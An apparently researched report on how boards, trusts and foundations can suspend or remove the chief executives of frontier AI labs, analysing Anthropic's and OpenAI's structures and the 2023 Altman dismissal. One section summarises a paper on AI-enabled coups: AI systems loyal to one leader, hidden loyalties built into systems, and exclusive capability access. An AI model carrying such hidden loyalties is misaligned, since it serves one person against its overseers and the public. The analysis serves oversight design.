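# Designing removal triggers for the chief executives of frontier AI laboratories

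## What is a removal trigger, and why is a laboratory chief a special case?

A removal trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, about who may suspend or remove the head of an organisation, on what grounds, by what vote and with what right of appeal. Constitutions contain such rules for presidents. Companies mostly rely on a looser arrangement, in which the board can dismiss the chief executive whenever it likes. This arrangement has come under strain at the companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A laboratory chief is the head of such a company, usually its chief executive. The design problem is what to do if the laboratory chief is the person to worry about.

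A complete trigger has five parts. If the rule lacks any of them, somebody has to improvise it during a crisis. The deciding body is whoever holds the power to act, such as a board, a trust, a regulator or a court. The grounds are the facts that must exist before that body may act. If the rule lists grounds, such as fraud or incapacity, lawyers call the removal "for cause"; if it lists none, the removal is "without cause". The voting threshold is the share of the deciding body that must agree, either a bare majority or a supermajority such as two thirds. The interim arrangement settles who runs the company and who holds the passwords between the first vote and the final outcome. A suspension always needs one, because it takes away the chief's authority only while someone examines the facts, whereas a removal is permanent. The appeal provision sets out where the chief can contest the decision,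 and by when.

### Office, seat and shares

A chief can lose the office, the board seat or the voting shares. The office is the job itself, with its authority over staff, money and systems. The board seat carries a vote among the directors who supervise that job, and the voting shares carry a say in who those directors are.

An invented company, Tarn AI, has five directors and 100 voting shares. Its founder is chief executive, sits on the board and owns 55 of the shares; investors own the other 45. On Monday the four other directors vote to dismiss the founder as chief executive. The founder loses that office but keeps the board seat and the 55 shares. On Tuesday the founder uses the shares to replace the four directors with friends. On Wednesday the new board gives the founder the job back, and everyone has acted lawfully throughout.

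The outcome depends on how many shares the founder holds and on the terms of the company's charter (its founding document, called the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware). With only 30 shares, the founder needs 21 more from the investors for Tuesday's events to happen. Or the founder may have all 55, but the charter reserves three of the other four seats for a separate class of stock that the founder does not own. Then the founder can replace only one director, the board still opposes the founder three to two, and the dismissal holds.

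A chief executive can also hold the office without a board seat. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI on those terms in November 2023, days after its board had dismissed him (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). At other companies, the chief executive gets a board seat automatically and loses it with the job.

Eldon Klaassen is a real counterpart to Tarn's founder. He founded the software company Allegro in 1984 and owned nearly all of it until outside investors put in $40 million. According to *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Justice Jacobs, 2014), the four other directors dismissed him as chief on 1 November 2012. He remained a director and still held most of the common stock. Seven months later he signed papers, as majority shareholder, that purported to remove two directors and elect three. A Delaware court upheld one removal and one election and rejected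 the rest. It also refused to reinstate him as chief, because he had by then behaved as though he accepted the dismissal. He had helped his successor settle in and had commented on the man's employment contract.

### The ordinary rule: dismissal without cause

Most large American companies register in Delaware, where the board may dismiss an officer at any time, for any reason or none, subject to the officer's contract. Vice Chancellor Noble (2015), in *Gorman v. Salamone*, found this power in section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, under which the board manages the company's business. He reasoned that deciding who runs the company from day to day is one of the main ways a board manages it. Lawyers often cite section 142 instead, but that section covers how a company chooses its officers, how long they serve and how it fills a vacancy, and it mentions removal without specifying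 who may remove an officer.

A board needs few votes to dismiss a chief executive. Under section 141(b), a majority of the directors present can act for the board, provided that a majority of all directors attend, unless the company's own documents demand more. On a board of five, two votes can be enough if only three directors attend. The board also need not warn the chief. In Klaassen's case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are not entitled to notice of what a regular meeting will discuss. Allegro's directors had deliberately kept their plan from Klaassen because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. In April 2026 the state's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning in a case about the grocery chain Market Basket. According to the law firm Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026),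 the court rejected the idea that a chief with the power to block a dismissal must get enough warning to use it. However, directors may not actively deceive the chief.

A board that surprises its chief can act before he responds, but a chief with enough votes can still undo the decision. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any or all directors, with or without cause. But shareholders normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms, and if one class of stock elects a particular director, only that class can remove him without cause. People who want to restrain a founder write in these provisions, which founders who want control avoid.

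A power that lets shareholders or an outside body dismiss the chief without the board needs to go in the company's charter. John Gorman, who could vote a majority of the stock of a financial company called Westech, tried to create such a power in the bylaws, the rules of procedure that rank below the charter. In 2014 he amended them to let shareholders dismiss officers, then used the new bylaw to replace the chief executive with himself. Noble struck the bylaw down because it took one of the directors' central decisions away from them, and remarked that a majority shareholder should use his votes to rebuild the board. He thought a bylaw might still set the steps a board follows to remove an officer. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, adds that a charter, unlike a bylaw, can reserve the removal of officers to shareholders.

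Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI later became one. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Directors therefore have more reasons they may act on, and can dismiss a chief executive who makes a great deal of money but endangers the stated purpose. The power to dismiss the chief executive still belongs to the board, and whoever elects the board can still replace it. The intended beneficiaries get no say. Under Delaware's provisions for these companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

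### A template: Section 4 of the 25th Amendment

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1967, has all five parts of a trigger. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet, or of another body that Congress names by law, declare in writing to the leaders of both chambers that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president then becomes acting president "immediately", according to a Heritage Foundation essay, before anyone has tested the claim. The president can contest it by declaring in writing that no inability exists, and takes the powers back unless the vice president and the same majority object within four days. If they object, Congress decides. It has 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session and 21 days to reach a decision, according to the constitutional text in GPO (1992), an official annotated edition. Keeping the president out requires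 a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which the Congressional Research Service (2021) says is counted among members present and voting. If the vote falls short, or the 21 days run out, the president resumes office.

The amendment's sequence is the useful part to borrow. A small group can act fast, a larger body has to confirm, and each deadline has a default outcome, so delay cannot leave the country without a settled leader. The mechanism is also strictly a suspension, because the president keeps the title and loses only the powers. Its weakness is the grounds, because the amendment does not define "inability" and interpreters have had to rely on its drafters' speeches.

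The thresholds carry over less well. The bar of two thirds of both chambers is very high because millions of people chose the president, and a company has no such electorate. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and the chief may own the shares. Copying the two-thirds rule into a charter would make a laboratory chief harder to dismiss than the head of an ordinary company. A president who survives a Section 4 contest still leaves when the term ends, but a chief has no fixed term. Klaassen had run Allegro for 28 years when his board acted. The president also cannot dismiss the vice president, who is elected, but a chief can dismiss deputies. If a trigger relied on those deputies to make the first declaration, the chief could fire them before they made it.

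### The argument for a special rule

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that leaders have long been restrained by their need for other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to fire, officials have to process orders and engineers have to keep things running, so enough refusals at once can stop a leader whom no formal rule would stop. AI systems able to do this work would remove that restraint, because one person could staff an army, a ministry or a company with systems that follow that person's orders.

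They describe three routes to that position. An institution might openly deploy AI systems loyal to its head. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then adopt. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to new capabilities, for instance in cyber attack, weapons design or strategy. The people they worry about include leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A laboratory chief has an advantage on the second and third routes because the company trains the systems and uses them before anyone outside does.

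When a board dismisses a chief today, the decision takes effect because other people act on it. Somebody closes the chief's account, the bank stops honouring the chief's signature, and managers take their instructions from someone else. A chief whose orders go straight to AI systems may not need those people to cooperate. If that is right, a vote to dismiss would have little effect unless the board also controlled the systems, and the board would have to arrange that control while human staff could still enforce its decision. The idea that a chief could do without staff is a forecast. Laboratories still depend on thousands of employees, and even a fully automated one would need chips, electricity and a bank. The strength of the argument depends on how soon AI systems could run a laboratory without its staff, and on whether anyone besides the chief could cut off the chief's access to those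 systems.

Boards also face a more ordinary difficulty already, which is that they may depend on the chief executive for information. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines how warnings about dangerous models reached OpenAI's board at the time. They passed through an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership appointed its members and chair. The board therefore depended on the chief's appointees for evidence it might need against the chief. Caputo concludes that some body must be able to override the chief executive, and that safety staff need protection from dismissal if that body is to learn anything. Boards outside AI can also be kept uninformed. Market Basket's directors learned of the company's new property purchases when the public did. But a laboratory's directors have fewer other ways of finding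 out than those of a supermarket chain, whose stores anyone can visit.

### The argument that ordinary law is enough

The Market Basket case is also the best evidence for making no change. As Vice Chancellor Laster recounts in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), Arthur Demoulas had run the chain very profitably since 2008 and saw little need for a board. He owned about 28 per cent of the stock. His three sisters together owned about 61 per cent, and over roughly five years they replaced his allies on the board with three independent directors. In spring 2025 those directors heard from two sources that his lieutenants were preparing a staff walkout. They formed a committee that excluded his one remaining ally on the board, suspended him and hired a law firm to investigate. After a failed mediation they dismissed him without cause. The court upheld all of these actions under the rule that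 judges defer to disinterested directors who act in good faith and with due care.

So a board with no special trigger suspended, investigated and removed its chief executive, and had the decision reviewed in court, in about a year. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance in CEO Removal* (2026) concludes from the judgment that directors may act on a credible risk before any harm occurs. The power to act that early is most of what a safety-minded designer would ask for.

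A special trigger might even weaken the board's power to remove the chief. The ordinary rule requires no grounds, but if a charter limits removal to a list of grounds, the chief can go to court and argue that the case is not on the list. Caputo points out that governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have for-cause protection so that a president cannot pressure them, and the same clause would protect a laboratory chief from the board.

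Giving two bodies the power to remove the same executive could also make a company unstable. One of Noble's objections to Gorman's bylaw was that if shareholders and the board had equal power to remove and appoint officers, each could keep replacing the other's choice indefinitely. Nobody could run a company that way, and a trust or regulator with a removal power alongside the board's could cause the same trouble unless the rule settled whose decision was final. Fan and Nguyen ask more broadly whether AI companies that build public purposes into unusual structures end up neglecting ordinary good governance.

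These are good objections to a badly drafted trigger, but they are a weaker defence of the ordinary rule, because Market Basket's directors won with a majority of the votes behind them. If the same three people sat on Tarn's board, they would be removed by Tuesday. The sisters also had five years to change the board, and there may not be that much time at a laboratory whose systems improve from month to month.

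An earlier round of the same family quarrel is more troubling. In 2014 a different board majority had dismissed Demoulas. Employees walked out for weeks, customers stayed away, and the company came close to bankruptcy. Demoulas and his sisters eventually bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned to running the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count such refusals as a check on leaders, but here they helped the leader against the board. If AI systems did the employees' work, no employees could walk out in support of either side, and the contest would go to whoever could still give the systems orders after the vote. The ordinary rule gives the board the power to dismiss but contains no interim arrangement, so it leaves to chance who that would be.

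## Who can remove the chiefs of the leading laboratories today?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, as at other Delaware companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive. These two companies differ in having a body above the board that exists to protect the company's mission and chooses some or all of the directors. That body cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it has to replace directors and rely on the new ones to vote for dismissal. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have no such body, and authority ultimately rests with founders who hold special voting power.

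### Anthropic's shares and seats

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, under a charter it had rewritten for the purpose. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, the company lists five classes of common stock with very different votes:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share carries one vote.
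- Class F is a single share that belongs to Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally (the "general vote").
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors and has no part in the general vote.
- Class E goes to employees other than those seven founders, and carries a vote only on certain limited matters.
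- Class N goes mainly to business partners, and has no vote except where the law requires one.

Under the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders in practice choose those three, because their share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A stock that they cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock by Zinner's figures, but they have even less say because they hold Class N. Their contracts with Anthropic govern its financing and its supply of computing power, and a supplier could in theory use those contracts to press for a change of chief executive. Zinner notes that the existence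 of such rights does not show that anyone has used them that way.

### The trust and the founders

Anthropic created the trust and its special stock when it closed an early funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements that keep them from having a financial interest in the company. In late October, four trustees were serving and the fifth position was vacant, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that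 month.

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Zinner describes this as a duty to give notice and mentions no veto. One member of the committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, who is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects only independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to a Reuters article carried by KSL.

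The trust has no direct power over the chief's job. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the prospectus that the trust's authority runs only through the directors it elects and removes. The trust also does not run the company from day to day or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. That account seems to be a rough translation, so its details call for some caution.

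Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how the company casts its Class F share, so any four members control the share, though Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than a bare majority. Dario Amodei is in a weaker position than Tarn's founder because he needs the votes of at least three other members.

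Those colleagues have not been a visible check so far. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a bloc that has stayed united since leaving OpenAI in 2020. Its members can also keep their votes without keeping their money in the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the controlling share. Issuing new stock does not dilute that say either.

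If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Only then could public shareholders decide who fills the three general seats. With seven founders, a deadlock requires an abstention or a departure, but a dispute over the chief could cause one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each "continuing" founder has one vote. If a chief whom the board had dismissed no longer counted as continuing, the six remaining founders could split three to three.

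In that event the founders' ordinary shares would start to matter. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of the seven, including some stock options and awards. The total is 1.7 billion, or about a tenth of the company going by Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for 5 per cent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities. His total exceeds the next founder's by only about a million, so the extra votes would rarely decide anything.

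### Counting votes on Anthropic's board

If all the directors attend, a bare majority decides, and the three directors elected by the general vote support the chief executive, dismissal requires the votes of all four of the trust's directors.

| Trust-elected directors | Votes to dismiss | Votes to keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in office, all for dismissal | 4 | 3 | Chief goes |
| Four in office, one backs the chief | 3 | 4 | Chief stays |
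| Three in office, all for dismissal | 3 | 3 | Chief stays |
| Three in office, one backs the chief | 2 | 4 | Chief stays |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, so a single vacancy among those four removes its majority. A board of seven normally needs four directors present to act. The four trust-elected directors can therefore meet without the others, and three of them can carry a vote. If only three remain, the chief's supporters could block any decision by staying away.

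Anthropic had such a vacancy in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of 7 October. The common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Loops inferred by elimination that it had also elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Jay Kreps had resigned in May from the fourth seat that the trust fills, and the trust had not yet replaced him.

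It is less certain whether the seat was still empty after the listing. The Reuters article about the October filing names Hastings as lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of a board committee on safety and risk, but mentions no fourth director from the trust. This is consistent with a continuing vacancy but doesn't prove it. The vacancy that Zinner found in the final prospectus is among the five trustees, not the seven directors.

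Under the Anthropic charter in force in early October, loops reports, the chief executive could break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. He would plainly have a conflict over his own dismissal, but he would not need the extra vote, since a tied motion fails. The rule would help him more if the board wanted an investigation first, as Market Basket's did, because it would have to vote for one. If the board split three to three on that vote, he might claim to have no conflict and use the tie-break to stop the inquiry from starting. Anthropic has since replaced that charter, so the rule may no longer apply.

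The trust can solve most of these problems by replacing any of its four directors who refuses to vote for dismissal with someone who will. If the trustees make this decision by majority, as they do when they appoint one another, three of them are enough. Those three are the smallest group at Anthropic that could get the chief dismissed against the wishes of everyone else, though they would need four directors willing to act. While only four trustees are serving, three must still agree, and a two-two split leaves the board unchanged.

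Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If whoever gives that approval sides with the chief, the trust may be unable to appoint a critic to the seat, and the board could stay split three to three. The trust would then lack a majority of votes even though it controls a majority of the seats.

Any four founders could instead use the Class F share to elect three directors who want the chief removed, but they would still need one of the trust's directors to join them. The listing increased the founders' power over removal by moving Razavi's seat, which investors used to elect separately, into the general vote. A founder majority that supports the chief can now also replace her if she turns against him.

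### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The trust appears to have the final say, except that the founders may be able to overrule it if the employees join them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, reads the October filing this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and he expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as their share lasts. Anthropic's description of Class E fits his reading, because stock with no claim on profits and a vote on only a few matters would make sense as a way to give employees a say in changes to the structure itself.

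This would be a change from the earlier charter, or at least make an existing power more visible. When loops read the charter in force in October, it contained no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The writer inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in its founding agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trustees had published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

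Earlier reports described one such route, in which holders of 85 per cent of the voting power could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. It is unclear whether that threshold survived the listing. If it did, and if it refers to the general vote, the founders' share would supply 50.1 of the 85 points. The other 34.9 would have to come from Class A holders, who have 49.9, so the holders of about 70 per cent of the Class A stock would have to agree. That would be hard to achieve in a dispute that divided investors. A rule requiring only the founders and a majority of employees would be much easier to satisfy, because they all work at the company and could vote within days.

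The exact conditions for ending the trust's power therefore matter a great deal for the removal of a chief. Suppose the trustees replace a reluctant director and the board dismisses Amodei by four votes to three. If the founders and employees can end the trust's power by the following week, they can elect a new board and reinstate him, much as Tarn's founder did. Trustees who expect that may never replace the director. If the override instead takes months, or needs the consent of people outside the company, the dismissal has time to take hold. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) leans towards the view that the structure is hard to change, reporting that amendments need substantial agreement from several parties. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, since founders and employees are several parties, but they are also the people who work most closely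 with the chief.

Anthropic has planned for the end of each special share. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews reports that the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Class A holders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the board divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders normally need cause to remove such directors, so a chief executive with friends in those seats could keep them there for some time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that stage. This does not impress him, because he sees the trustees as suited to good corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

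The trust's share has no expiry date, but the company has planned for the possibility that it disappears. Reuters reports that directors would then still be subject to charter provisions about the public benefit purpose. Those provisions cover what directors should weigh, but they would not give anyone outside the general vote a way to replace the directors.

### OpenAI: one foundation above every director

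OpenAI's chain of control is simpler. Before October 2025, the directors of a non-profit controlled a for-profit subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. In an October 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the Foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. This authority does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake in the company, which is 26 per cent.

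On paper, the OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position than Anthropic's trust. The trust can win a board vote only if all four of its directors vote together, whereas the Foundation can replace the entire board and has no rival group of directors to outvote. This power is also written into an agreement with a state official, who would have grounds to object if OpenAI dropped it in a later reorganisation. However, a non-profit has no shareholders and its directors normally choose their own successors, so outsiders have no ordinary vote to replace the Foundation's directors.

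Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this arrangement. A director who has just voted to keep the chief is unlikely to vote at the Foundation to remove the directors who did the same. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants. But she worries that directors who serve on the commercial board may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

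Overlap between the two boards limits how much the Foundation adds as a check on the chief. In a hypothetical case, a commercial board has seven directors, all of whom also sit on a Foundation board of nine. Dismissing the chief through the commercial board takes four votes. If only three directors want to act, the two Foundation members who don't sit on the commercial board could join them to form a majority of five out of nine. The Foundation could then remove the other four directors from the commercial board, and the remaining three could dismiss the chief. The Foundation therefore lowers the number of shared directors who must agree only from four to three. If it had five members of its own rather than two, for a total of twelve, only two shared directors would need to agree.

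At least two directors of the OpenAI Foundation have no vote on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a Foundation director in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. An observer can hear what the chief tells the company's directors and report it to the Foundation. This partly addresses Caputo's worry about a board that relies on the chief's appointees for warnings.

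### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its powers come from the same memorandum. It can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, management decides on releases under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, as chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

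The committee can therefore overrule Altman on a release, but it cannot remove him. This is an advantage for people who fear that a removal power is too blunt to use, because directors who doubt one decision can block it without starting a fight over who leads the company. The power to block releases does less about the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, because a chief who wanted to use a model in secret would not need to release it. If a chief ignored the committee, its members would have to persuade the rest of the Foundation's board to act against the company's directors, and the overlap between the two boards would again be a problem.

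Anthropic is less explicit about who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a clear mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee. Before the listing, according to loops, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors. This gave the trustees advance notice, but any response still depended on the same narrow majority.

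### OpenAI's reported two-thirds rule

According to accounts of court filings, an OpenAI bylaw allows the board to dismiss the chief executive only if two thirds of the directors who are not employees agree. These accounts are second-hand and may omit wording that affects how the bylaw applies, so the arithmetic below assumes they are accurate.

The reported bylaw would make it little or no harder to dismiss the chief when every director attends. On a board made up of the chief and six outside directors, dismissal would take four votes under either the bylaw or an ordinary majority rule. With eight outside directors, the bylaw would require six votes instead of five. The bylaw would make a bigger difference when directors are absent. If only four of the seven directors attended a meeting, three could dismiss the chief under Delaware's default rule. If the bylaw's two thirds refers to all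 outside directors rather than those present, dismissal would still take four votes, and an outside director's absence would have the same effect as a vote to keep the chief.

The bylaw would also leave the Foundation's power intact. If three of the six outside directors refused to dismiss the chief, the Foundation could replace them, and the new board could reach the two-thirds threshold. The threshold therefore protects a chief only while the Foundation agrees with the board, or while too many of its members sit on both boards. Outsiders have trouble judging how likely that is because, as Aprill observes, these companies have to disclose little about their governance.

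The table compares the two chains. "Default" means the figure comes from the ordinary rule for boards rather than a special provision.

| Company and body | Power over the chief | Vote needed | Who can replace its members | Source's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, board of directors | Can dismiss the chief | Four of seven if all attend (default) | The trust for four seats, the general vote for three | Zinner, November 2026 |
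| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | Three of five trustees, if a majority decides | The trustees themselves | Zinner, November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Founder LLC | Decides the election of three directors | Four of seven founders | Nobody; its share lapses if fewer than three founders remain | Lichtenberg, October 2026 |
| OpenAI, commercial board | Can dismiss the chief | A majority of those present (default), or two thirds of outside directors if the reported bylaw applies | The OpenAI Foundation | Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |
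| OpenAI Foundation, board | Appoints and removes every commercial director | A majority of those present (default) | Normally its own directors | Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |

### Companies where founders hold the votes

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026. Reuters, in its September article on Founder LLC, wrote that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive, while Anthropic's spread power among a group of colleagues. This difference matters most when the chief executive is the problem. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can side against the other three. Where the chief executive holds the controlling votes, a board that dismisses him has to expect what happened to Tarn's directors on Tuesday.

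Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and his shares, most of which carry ten votes each, have long given him a majority of the votes. Other shareholders can propose resolutions but cannot pass one that he opposes. According to Reuters, activists tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety. Regulators and courts can make such a company pay, but the other shareholders could not have used the dispute to replace Zuckerberg.

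Investors have been willing to buy shares on these terms. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control, so these returns do not show that weak shareholders make a company prosper. But they suggest that stock market investors will not press laboratories to make their chiefs easier to dismiss.

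DeepSeek is a private Chinese company, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had a controlling interest when its models became famous in early 2025. Under Chinese company law, the shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints and dismisses the manager who runs the company. As under Delaware law, a founder who controls the shares can therefore choose the directors who have the power to dismiss him.

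The head of Google DeepMind is the easiest of these chiefs to remove, because the laboratory is a division of Google. The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can replace the division's head without calling a shareholders' meeting. Alphabet's board can dismiss the chief executive, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still held a majority of shareholder votes in 2025 through their shares, which carry ten votes each. If a dispute over removing DeepMind's head went far enough, the two founders would decide it, although they no longer run the company.

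## What have real attempts to remove an AI company's chief shown?

In November 2023, the board of a non-profit governed OpenAI. The non-profit had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and they had no reason to fear what Tarn's founder did to his board on Tuesday. Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take him back, and three of those four gave up their seats.

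### From Friday to Tuesday

Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chairman), and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three held no shares in it. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

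The directors' doubts had grown over months. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the account in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 260 people. By this account, the directors knew the company mainly through Altman's reports and their personal contacts. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people, and Sutskever brought the directors similar complaints. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing him after 12 months. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the trouble would continue.

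Altman then took offence at a paper Toner had co-written that discussed how the release of ChatGPT had added to competitive pressure while Anthropic held back its model. He told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever checked with that director, who denied it and had not read the paper. If the story is accurate, directors could no longer rely on Altman to tell them what their colleagues thought.

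They planned the dismissal in secret because they expected Altman to block it if he found out. On Thursday evening they told Murati and asked her to become interim chief. She accepted, and was confident that she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. On Friday Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman, who was not at the meeting, lost the chairmanship but kept his job. He quit the same day.

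OpenAI (2023) publicly said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". At a staff meeting about two hours later, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever answered that he could not go into details.

By Saturday, according to Fan and Nguyen, the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. Murati was soon working for his return too. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief in three days. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory at the company. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote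 that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

An early count was nearly 670 signatures. The total passed 700 out of about 770 employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed within days of telling Altman that he had been removed.

Under Tuesday's agreement, Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders, who had been ready to hire everyone if he could not return.

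### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the firm's conclusions.

WilmerHale found that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that their public statement had given their reasons accurately. They had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors and customers. WilmerHale was more critical of their procedure. They had worked to a shortened timetable, without giving important stakeholders notice, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had believed they were solving a management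 problem and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company.

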